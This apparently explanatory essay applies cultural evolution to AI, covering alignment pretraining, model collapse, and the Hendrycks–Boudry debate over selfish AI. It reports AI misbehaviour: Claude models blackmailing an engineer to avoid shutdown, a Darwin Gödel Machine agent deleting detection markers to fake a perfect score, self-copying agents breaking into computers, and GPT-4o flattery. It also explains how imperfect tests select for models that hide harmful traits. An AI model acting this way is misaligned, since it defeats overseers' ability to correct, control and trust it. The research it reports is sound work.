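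Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" after hearing that it was a sign of AI writing. Newer models also used it less. Word choice is a convention, and neither part of the study measured values. But if people don't notice that they are copying something, they cannot reject it, and they apparently began to reject "delve" only after it had become notorious.

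### What models learn from writing about AI

Much of what people have written about artificial intelligence describes machines that deceive or destroy their makers. A model trained on this text might learn that AI systems behave badly and then behave that way itself, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most of the text about AI and text about sinister non-human minds. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of invented stories, articles and papers, which made up about 1 per cent of their training text. One model's invented documents showed AIs behaving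 badly when something important was at stake, and the other's showed them behaving well.

The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers had based the invented documents on the scenarios drawn from articles, but not on those from a textbook.

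| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The increase from 45 to 51 per cent with bad examples did not extend to the textbook scenarios, and it may be partly chance because the researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition. Good examples also worked when the researchers used them only in the last 1 per cent of training. All four models then went through the same fine-tuning, including some safety training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the misaligned action 9 per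 cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. After fine-tuning, the model trained on bad examples did slightly better than the model trained on ordinary text, which the theory would not predict.

These are choices between two written descriptions, so they are closer to stated values than to conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when they can act. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned about AI from human writing, probably science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on positive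 stories that were not about blackmail, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

Text can also change what a model learns from its own conduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on tasks became misaligned in other ways. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers first trained the models on documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad.

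Other researchers have found much weaker effects. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the models ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the first two copies did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests where models acted over many steps, the three did not differ significantly.

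If documents about good and bad AIs have the same effect on a model, imitation of those AIs can't explain it. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment a more salient issue for the model. Similarly, a person who reads about embezzlement may become more careful with money, whether or not the embezzler gets caught.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training overrides what a model has read. They invented a world in which an AI decides which trading ship to send on a voyage. Some models read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, while others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90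 per cent of the time and the second chose profit 92 per cent of the time, so what the models had read determined how they generalised from the same examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that clearly favoured the other motive. The charter models now followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but their answers in conversation showed about as much knowledge of it and support for it as before. A similar gap appeared in a model trained by rewarding its answers. It sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship anyway.

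Reading about a rule also worked much less well than practising it. When the final training demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, a model that had read about all seven followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had not read the charter. The difference was smaller when the reading described these two rules without examples of anyone following them.

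The results conflict less than they seem to, because training text apparently gives a model defaults that affect its conduct where later training leaves a question open. Anthropic's later training agreed with its documents and the effect lasted, whereas even a few contradictory examples overrode the charter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. Human writing about AI is therefore likely to matter most in situations that developers did not think to cover, though OpenAI's results give reason to doubt that it matters in all of them.

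### When models learn from earlier models

If each generation of models trains on text from the one before, rare traits may disappear. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called this model collapse. The simplest version is the neutral model without invention. Suppose a model reproduces every trait in its training text at exactly the right rate, and the next model trains on M texts sampled from it. A trait with a share q of the texts is missing from the sample with probability

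(1 − q)^M

If one text in a thousand mentions a certain custom, a random sample of a thousand texts has a 37 per cent chance of leaving it out entirely. A trait missing from the sample can't return, because the next model isn't trained on it. After enough generations, only one variant is left.

With 10,000 texts instead of 1,000, the probability of losing the custom in one generation falls to about 1 in 22,000. Real training sets are much larger, so sampling alone threatens only extremely rare traits, such as a moral view that a handful of people have written about.

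Errors in learning speed up the process, as do text-generation methods that favour likely words. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from the articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated this over several generations. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations. In cultural evolution terms, the experiment therefore combined drift with something like conformity bias.

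The models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict real text, rose from about 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a model prompted with a passage about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits in various colours. So the models lost rare traits and also produced text that the original model would hardly ever have written. When the researchers kept a random 10 per cent of the original data in each generation, performance got only slightly worse.

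Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers seldom throw away old data. The team trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose with every generation when each model's output replaced the earlier data, but it stayed the same or fell when the output was added to the original stories and all earlier output.

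They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Let E be the error of the first model, caused by random noise in its data. If new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of noise, so the error after n generations is nE. If data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore has 1/i of the influence on the model, and the squared error it adds is 1/i² as large. The total is at most

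E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = Eπ²/6 ≈ 1.64E

So the error never grows by more than 64 per cent, however many generations follow.

However, average error can stay low while rare traits disappear. In an experiment with face images, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data preserved major differences, such as those between men and women, but later models no longer seemed to generate faces with glasses. Anyone concerned about minority values should therefore check for them specifically.

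Part of the remaining dispute is over what "collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term when error keeps growing from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it when a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model can collapse even if its error stops growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, which can also happen while error stays bounded.

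Researchers agree more about the extremes. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but a high enough share of real data keeps them stable. Checking synthetic data before training on it also helps, according to work reviewed in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026). Repeated training on generated data can even make the data more orderly. In the simplified mathematical model in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, successive learners trained on generated data settle on a structured set of examples instead of degrading. This stable set resembles an attractor, and the added order may come from losing unusual cases.

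### People as part of the loop

Yakura and colleagues point out that new human writing, which is supposed to protect models from collapse, is no longer independent of the models. If people pick up a model's habits, those habits will appear in their unassisted speech and writing. Text from before 2022 is free of this influence, but it gets more out of date every year.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose people originally use some phrase at a rate h₀ and now use it at a rate h. A model uses it b percentage points more often than its training text does. With each model release, people move a fraction a of the way towards the model's rate and a fraction r of the way back towards their original habit. If every model trains only on old human text, its rate is always h₀ + b, and people settle at

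h = h₀ + ab/(a + r)

If every model instead trains on what people currently write, its rate is h + b. The model then always stays ahead of them, and they settle at

h = h₀ + ab/r

With b = 5 points, a = 0.10 and r = 0.05, people end up 3.3 points above their original rate in the first case and 10 points above it in the second. The closed loop triples the change, even though the model's bias and people's readiness to copy it are the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the whole loop for any value.

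The history of "delve" suggests that the loop can also correct itself, since people began to avoid the word and newer models used it less. People would not react this way to a bias they hadn't noticed. Most people also talk to one of a few models, so the same bias reaches a very large audience. Yakura and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated social network in which one speaker never changes its preferred word. The word spread much further when that speaker was connected to many people, and it reached some who had no direct contact with the speaker.

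The loop also makes culture harder to predict. Guilbeault and colleagues compare this to the uncertainty principle in physics. Researchers can use language models to describe a culture more precisely than before, but the same models are now part of that culture and change how it develops.

### Where the comparison with genes fails

The gene variants for digesting milk arose by random mutation, and dairying only affected how many descendants their carriers left. Training, by contrast, writes patterns from text directly into a model's weights. Biologists have reason to suspect selection when a gene variant is common wherever people have long kept dairy cattle, but selection isn't needed to explain why a model's habits match its training text. The weights are largely a compressed version of the text, so the two are not independent systems.

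Developers also choose and filter the training text. Tice and colleagues' filter for writing about AI flagged 9.3 per cent of the documents used in the main part of training, and a company could remove or rewrite such documents before training. Dairy cattle may therefore be a better comparison for models than dairy farmers, because farmers deliberately bred cows to give more milk, whereas the human ability to drink it evolved without anyone planning it.

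Model weights may change faster than human values. Companies release new models every few months, while a person may keep the same religion or political views for life. A change in weights could easily come before a change in human values.

Something closer to dual inheritance happens when culture changes which models people favour. If readers begin to despise writing that sounds like a chatbot, developers have a reason to keep model versions that sound less like one. Yakura and colleagues think OpenAI reacted this way to the publicity about "delve". If so, a cultural change affected selection among models, as dairying affected selection on genes for digesting milk. Unlike herders, who could not choose their genes, developers can also train the habit away.

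### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Dual inheritance still treats the human as the individual that evolves. In 2025, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could eventually become a single evolutionary individual. The precedents are what biologists call major transitions, in which things that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. The cells of all animals and plants, for instance, descend from a partnership between two microbes. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes the idea as speculative but lists some early signs: people's growing dependence on AI, AI's influence on whom they meet and what work they get, and the feedback between training and human behaviour.

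Dependence alone would not be enough. According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the combination of human and AI would itself have to reproduce, and its offspring would have to inherit its traits. Combinations would also have to differ from one another in ways that affected how many offspring they left. He considers three routes:

- **Lasting AI systems that don't reproduce.** Today's language models mostly fit this description. They can change the conditions under which people live and have children, but the combination has no offspring.
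- **AI systems that reproduce and evolve by themselves.** They could enter partnerships with people, as the two microbes did, though their interests might also conflict.
- **AI that children inherit from their parents.** A society could, for example, give each child a system derived from the ones its parents used. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

Few families today pass a distinct AI on to their children. Millions of customers share the same weights, so one family's AI would differ from another's mainly in its notes and settings, which parents seldom pass on. Companies also replace the model for everyone at once, which would remove any differences that families had built up in the weights. A company might release dozens of models between a person's birth and the birth of her first child.

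Businesses could reach this point sooner. Firms already vary and compete, but they don't normally produce new firms that resemble them. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm's routines, knowledge and decision-making methods were stored in an AI system that someone could copy to start another firm with new staff. Competition would then favour the combinations of firm and AI system that were copied most reliably, and firms would probably come to hire and keep employees who complied with the system.

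In every known transition, the parts lost some of their independence. One of the two microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried because many earlier transitions led to more complex and stable forms of life, though a stable whole can still be bad for one of its parts.

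## Deliberate design and the inheritance of learned traits

Rainey's scenarios depend on natural selection acting on humans and AI together. Researchers disagree about whether it acts on AI systems by themselves, because engineers design these systems for particular effects and a model can pass on what it has learned. These facts weaken some predictions borrowed from biology, such as that competition will make AI systems selfish. They are less of a problem for cultural evolution theory, which has covered deliberate improvement since the 1980s.

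### Lewontin's conditions and the case for selfish AI

In 1970 Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must differ, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. Suppose finches on an island have beaks of different sizes, birds with large beaks raise more chicks, and chicks grow beaks like their parents'. Large beaks will then become more common. The conditions do not require genes, so they can apply to anything that leaves successors.

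The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems meet all three. Companies, armies and private users want different things, so many different systems exist. New systems resemble old ones because developers modify earlier versions, imitate them, or reuse their data and architecture. And some systems win more users and imitators than others. His argument then has four steps:

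1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries may make this selection stronger than developers' safety measures.
3. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism are unlikely to hold between advanced AI and humans.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

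For the second step, Hendrycks imagines a company whose AI has successfully produced advertisements from detailed human descriptions for a year. The company then finds it more efficient to just ask for a new campaign based on past successes. He expects companies that resist such delegation to lose to those that accept it. He acknowledges that the strength of this pressure depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how fiercely their owners compete.

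In the third step, "selfish" means that a system's behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the tendency spreads without lions intending to pass on their genes. Similarly, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything that an agent told never to break it can do, and more, so it will tend to do better and more companies will copy it. Animals help others mainly when the others are relatives or can return the favour, and Hendrycks doesn't expect kinship or reciprocity to give highly capable AI systems much reason to help people.

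This definition is broad enough to cover an AI that takes over somebody's job without knowing that the person exists. This breadth makes the third step easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because the conclusion then covers ordinary automation as well as systems that deceive their owners.

### How Darwinian AI change is

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept the first step but deny that the conclusion follows. They rely on Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who argued in 2009 that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Animals are a clear case, while most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce but do not mutate. The table compares animals with AI models on the most relevant criteria.

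| | Animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new traits | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly changes that developers expect to help |
| Size of the changes | Usually small | Sometimes very large, as when a company trains a new model from scratch |
| Descent | A branching tree with one or two parents each | Tangled, since developers borrow from rivals |
| Selection | No one directs it | People choose, with aims of their own |

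These differences are not equally important. Leading companies typically make large changes between models, but Hugging Face hosts lineages of fine-tuned models nearly 40 generations deep, in which changes are often small. When models inherit traits from several sources, selection is harder to trace, but it can still occur. Bacteria, for example, pass genes to one another across species and still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

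Hendrycks' appendix states the conditions more strictly, requiring that variation persist without any bias in how it develops. Messages between agents often don't meet this requirement, because agents tend to rewrite them in the same direction. Copied weights do meet it, but exact copying produces no new variation.

Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important difference, especially in selection. Lewontin's conditions are met whether drought or a breeder kills the small-beaked finches. But the outcome may be completely different, because a breeder can select for gentleness. In their view, Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to establish that AI systems undergo natural selection, then predicts selfishness from the results of blind selection.

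### Domestication and ferality

Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. An animal whose ancestors were domesticated goes feral when it escapes this control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard because most choose their own mates.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI models are thoroughly domesticated, because people decide which ones to build, release and discard. GPT-5 did not emerge from competition among slightly different copies of GPT-4. Similar control over dogs has made many breeds meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding for many generations. But domestication does not guarantee docility, since some people have bred dogs to fight. An army that selects the deadliest AI weapons would also be domesticating them.

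Hendrycks had already considered artificial selection and found the distinction between it and natural selection unhelpful. He argues that developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive. If one developer selects against selfishness, its systems may lose to a less careful rival's, and once a society depends on a system, it may be too late to select against it.

Boudry and Friederich reply that markets can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers want safe flights, regulators investigate accidents, and a carrier that neglects security can go bankrupt, as Pan Am did after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses than a reactor, so regulators will find it harder to list what can go wrong. Developers also understand models less well than engineers understand aircraft. And while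 airline passengers benefit directly from safety, a company that buys a slightly deceptive sales agent may profit from it while the deception harms its customers. The comparison therefore holds best when a product's faults harm its buyers.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels contributed a paper to this debate in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, draws a distinction close to the one between domesticated and feral. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from the environment without anyone setting criteria.

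An early example of the second is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that exploited other programs, and then parasites of those parasites, though none of the programs was intelligent. The three researchers also point out that the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain. They therefore think evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence.

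*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives a reason to doubt that experience with breeding animals is reassuring. Farmers selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, which had little effect on whether people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. The article adds that any imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

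Suppose, for example, that among 1,000 candidate models, 100 have a harmful trait and show it openly, while 20 have the trait and hide it during tests. A test that rejects 90 per cent of the open cases and 10 per cent of the hidden ones leaves 10 open cases and 18 hidden ones. The share of harmful models falls from 12 to about 3 per cent, but the share of those harmful models that hide the trait rises from 17 to 64 per cent. Repeating the test would remove few of the hidden cases.

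Boudry and Friederich anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a model would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair point against a purely Darwinian account, but it is less reassuring in practice, because training can produce a bad disposition for other reasons, and selection by imperfect tests would then favour the models that hide it.

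### Boudry's answers in 2026

Boudry replied in Quillette in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a version of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer essay on his own site. In the longer essay, he denies that greater ability brings a desire to escape, noting that chess programs have been stronger than any human for decades and are no harder to control. This example gives his claim limited support because a chess program can only play chess. Deceiving its owner would not help it win, but deception might well help an agent with a budget, a deadline and a supervisor.

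The three researchers had also objected that control is no longer centralized once anyone can download a model and modify it. Boudry compares this to crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders shaped without a common plan. Their varied aims produced many kinds of dog, so he expects varied aims to make it less likely that all AI systems become selfish. This argument fails if most users reward the same thing, because their separate choices would then push AI systems in the same direction.

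Platforms may also select models for holding users' attention, and criminals may select them for attacking computers. Boudry agrees, but calls this breeding by people with bad intentions, like the design of addictive cigarettes. That comparison helps assign blame more than it helps predict what will happen. Hendrycks predicted that harmful traits would spread because they are profitable, and cigarettes are a good example of a harmful product that spread for that reason.

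The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the versions that do well on programming tests produce the next ones. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry considers it a breeding programme because people wrote the tests.

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stress that breeders can test only a system's outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems broke into computers to copy themselves. They accept that this is not yet evolution, but they want regulation before anyone is certain of the danger, because the worst outcome could be the collapse of society.

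Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always judged by outward behaviour and knew nothing of genetics until recently. He also objects that precaution causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. On deception, he argues that a moth whose wings imitate an owl's eyes deceives birds in a meaningful sense, because moths with better imitations leave more offspring. When a chatbot says something false, its future does not depend on whether anyone believes it.

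That is often true of a single answer from a deployed model. But during training, approving an answer makes similar answers more likely, and developers may keep or drop a version of the model depending on how much users like it. If users approve more often when they are misled, the tendency to mislead them gets the kind of feedback Boudry requires.

Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but Boudry expects some to escape eventually, by accident or through malice. He thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping to hunt down the feral ones. A reader of his second essay countered by citing the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that control can fail, but agents become feral only if they also form lineages, in which copies inherit whatever made earlier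 agents successful. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot act on this distinction until they can measure when a system has become capable of evolving.

The argument has mostly been about models, but developers have much less control over the text that agents exchange. Nobody controlled which messages agents copied on the German wiki, where a message can change, spread and compete without any developer choosing it. The experiments with mind viruses produced messages that kept spreading after they had lost their original content. A company that fully controls its models' weights can still have very little control over what its agents learn from one another.

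### Lamarck and guided variation

The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck published a theory of evolution in 1809, fifty years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He held that animals strengthen the organs they use and pass these changes on to their young. On this view, a blacksmith's children would be born with a tendency toward strong arms. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) recounts that Darwin accepted a version of this idea and that biologists gave it up only when they understood genes. Recent work on chemical changes that affect how genes are used has partly reopened the question.

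Culture routinely passes on acquired improvements. If a blacksmith finds a better way to temper steel, his apprentice learns it. Some researchers therefore call cultural evolution partly Lamarckian, though others disagree. One reason for doubt is that Lamarck's law concerns changes in a body that somehow reach a separate hereditary material, whereas a technique is both what is improved and what is passed on.

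AI is closer to Lamarckian inheritance on this point than human culture is. Suppose an agent finds a better way to search a database and writes it in its notes. If a developer trains the next model on those notes, what the agent learned in its context enters its successor's weights.

Boyd and Richerson included such improvement in their 1985 models under the name of guided variation. Learners acquire a trait from others, change it towards what seems better to them, and pass on the changed version. If x is the trait they acquire, g the form they are aiming for and λ the fraction of the gap they close, they pass on

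x' = x + λ(g − x)

With x = 0.5, g = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the next generation starts at 0.62 and the one after it at 0.70, even if no one fails or dies out.

Guided variation can also work without existing differences between individuals, which selection requires. If a thousand copies of a model have identical notes, selection has no effect, but all thousand could improve if each learned from its own mistakes. Cultural evolution theory already covers deliberate change of this kind, so AI change can be deliberate and still count as cultural evolution. Its deliberateness is a stronger objection to predictions that depend on selection alone.

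Whether it helps to inherit learned improvements depends on how much effort learning takes and how quickly the environment changes. Thomsen and Rasmussen simulated agents that gathered resources, reproduced and had to match a changing environment. Some evolved by mutation and selection alone, some also learned, and some passed on what they had learned. Those that passed on their learning did best when learning took little effort and the environment changed quickly. When learning took a lot of effort or the environment changed slowly, agents that did not learn could overtake them.

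### A model of three speeds

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, which Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao published in November 2026, puts selection, inherited learning and deliberate search into one mathematical model. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and only individuals that have chosen the matching action have offspring. The first state occurs with probability p, and each individual chooses the first action with probability f. If successful individuals have m offspring each, the expected logarithm of the lineage's growth is

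log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. If all members of a lineage chose the action more likely to succeed, the lineage would die out the first time the less likely state occurred. It does better when its members divide between the actions in proportion to the probability of each state.

The growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently is

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

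In information theory, this quantity is the relative entropy between the environment's probability distribution and the lineage's, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the right behaviour is 0.9 and the inherited one is 0.5, the loss is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats per generation. The lineage's growth factor in each generation is then typically 69 per cent of what it could be, so after ten generations the lineage has about a fortieth of the members it could have had.

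Lo and Zhao suppose that the environment changes permanently, so that the old behaviour is now wrong. A few individuals happen to have the right behaviour already. The population can adapt in three ways:

| Mechanism | What happens in each generation | Long-run rate at which the loss shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The few with the right behaviour have more offspring | 2Δ |
| Lamarckian | The others also close a fraction λ of the gap by learning, and pass this on | −2 ln(1 − λ) |
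| Agent-directed | Before learning, they also try n variants and keep the best | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G |

Δ is the loss from the old behaviour, and G is the average gain from keeping the best of the variants. Each rate contains a factor of 2 because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining gap.

Search always adds speed. Inherited learning beats selection in the long run only if

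λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

To outpace selection, learners have to close more than 7.8 per cent of the gap in each generation when the right behaviour changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and more than 31 per cent when it changes from 0.5 to 0.9. The second figure is higher because selection removes the old behaviour faster the worse it has become.

In simulations of the smaller change, one individual in 10,000 had the right behaviour at the start, learners closed 10 per cent of the gap, and each variant could close up to half of it. Reducing the loss to 1 per cent of its initial value took about 145 generations by selection alone, 22 with inherited learning, 6.2 with learning and one variant per generation, and 3.9 with learning and ten variants. Much of the delay under selection alone comes from waiting for a very rare type to become common. The model also leaves out mutation, so under selection alone the right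 behaviour can spread only from the few individuals that start with it.

Extra variants help most on easy problems. If a single attempt can come arbitrarily close to the right behaviour, the gain from trying n variants is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which keeps growing as n increases. But if no attempt can close more than half the gap, the gain never exceeds 0.69, however large n is. An agent that optimises only for speed would still try as many variants as it could. Lo and Zhao give the example of the 10,000 or so OpenAI agents that worked in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the agents had reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours.

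### Searching for the wrong thing

So far the model assumes that the evaluator who compares the variants knows which is best. Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target. They prove that the agents approach this target exactly as fast as they would have approached the right one. More search brings the agents to the wrong target sooner, but it can't remove the loss that comes from the target being wrong.

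Suppose the right behaviour is 0.9, the agents start at 0.5 and the evaluator rewards 0.3. Their scores improve in every generation, so a developer who looked only at the scores would miss that their real loss rises from 0.37 nats to 0.79.

Natural selection can correct the error if some individuals have kept the right behaviour and reproduction depends on real outcomes. But the correction is slow when the error is small. If the evaluator's target were 0.85 instead of 0.9, the population's loss would take more than 200 generations to fall by a factor of 100 at the long-run rate. And if customers judge an AI by the same mistaken standard as its developers, selection among products does not correct the error.

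In the Darwin Gödel Machine, developers used special markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent falsely reported using a tool. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. People had chosen the test and controlled which agents reproduced, so the system was domesticated by Boudry's definition. Domestication did not prevent the false score, because the test measured the markers rather than whether agents had really used the tool.

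Boudry and Hendrycks disagree mainly about how blind the selection of AI systems is. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can be entirely deliberate, and the result still depends on how well the selection criterion matches what people want. The model has only one behaviour and assumes that attempts always move towards the target, so its numbers are not forecasts. But the conclusion requires little more than a mistaken evaluator and agents that are good at satisfying that evaluator.

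### Values written down by developers

Developers now publish some of their criteria. Anthropic began training its models on a written constitution in 2022. In the original method, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model also judged which of two answers followed them better. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution that gives reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers. In May 2024 OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company uses it to guide the people who rate answers, and has trained some models to reason about the text of its safety rules.

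When developers select for agreement with a written description of a model's intended values, they are using an unusually explicit form of guided variation. They can revise the description between models, and it survives even when they discard the old weights and start again. Hendrycks' argument gives such a document too little weight, since a company can write down a value that brings it no advantage and train for it anyway.

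When Claude writes examples of what the constitution requires, however, the next model learns Claude's reading of the document as well as the text. A misreading could therefore persist even if the text stayed the same. Other parts of training may also override the document if they reward different behaviour. For example, the models that dispatched trading ships could have learned their charter well and still put profit first.

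### Flattery chosen by users

OpenAI faced this conflict in April 2025. Its Model Spec already included an instruction that models should not flatter users. On 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users who tried it in a comparison seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, and it released the update.

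Users did part of the selecting in this case, judging each answer by how it made them feel at that moment. Probably few of them wanted an assistant that praised everything, and the developers did not want one either. Hendrycks had predicted in 2023 that rewarding human approval would produce models that tell people what they want to hear. The case supports his view of what competition for approval favours. It also supports Boudry, since the developers, like breeders, noticed the change and reversed it within days.

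Darwin called it unconscious selection when people keep the animals they like best and so change a breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich mention this middle category but build their argument on the contrast between blind and intelligent selection. Much of the selection by AI users seems to be unconscious in Darwin's sense, since users make each choice for a purpose but don't intend the overall result.

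Flattery was also easy to catch because it was obvious in ordinary conversation and millions of people could see it. A tendency to give slightly too much reassurance about medical symptoms might win just as many positive ratings without drawing public attention.

### Users who kept a model alive

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had come to see the older model as a friend. Within about a day, the company said it would bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

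Hendrycks had also predicted something like this, writing that charming AI systems would create emotional dependency and that people would then be outraged at proposals to destroy them. Here, a vocal group of customers selected for warmth and familiarity. They were numerous and loud enough to make the removal difficult, and did not have to be a majority. Nothing indicates that GPT-4o was trying to survive, but a disposition from its earlier training helped to keep it in service.

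A model can stay in service without passing its traits to later models, though. The protests saved a set of weights without changing them. They affected later models separately, when OpenAI adjusted GPT-5 to be warmer and friendlier about a week after the launch. The company said its tests showed no increase in flattery. Developers had deliberately copied a popular trait into a different model, which is the kind of tangled descent that Boudry and Friederich describe.

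OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when by its own figures about 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it each day. Some of those users protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.
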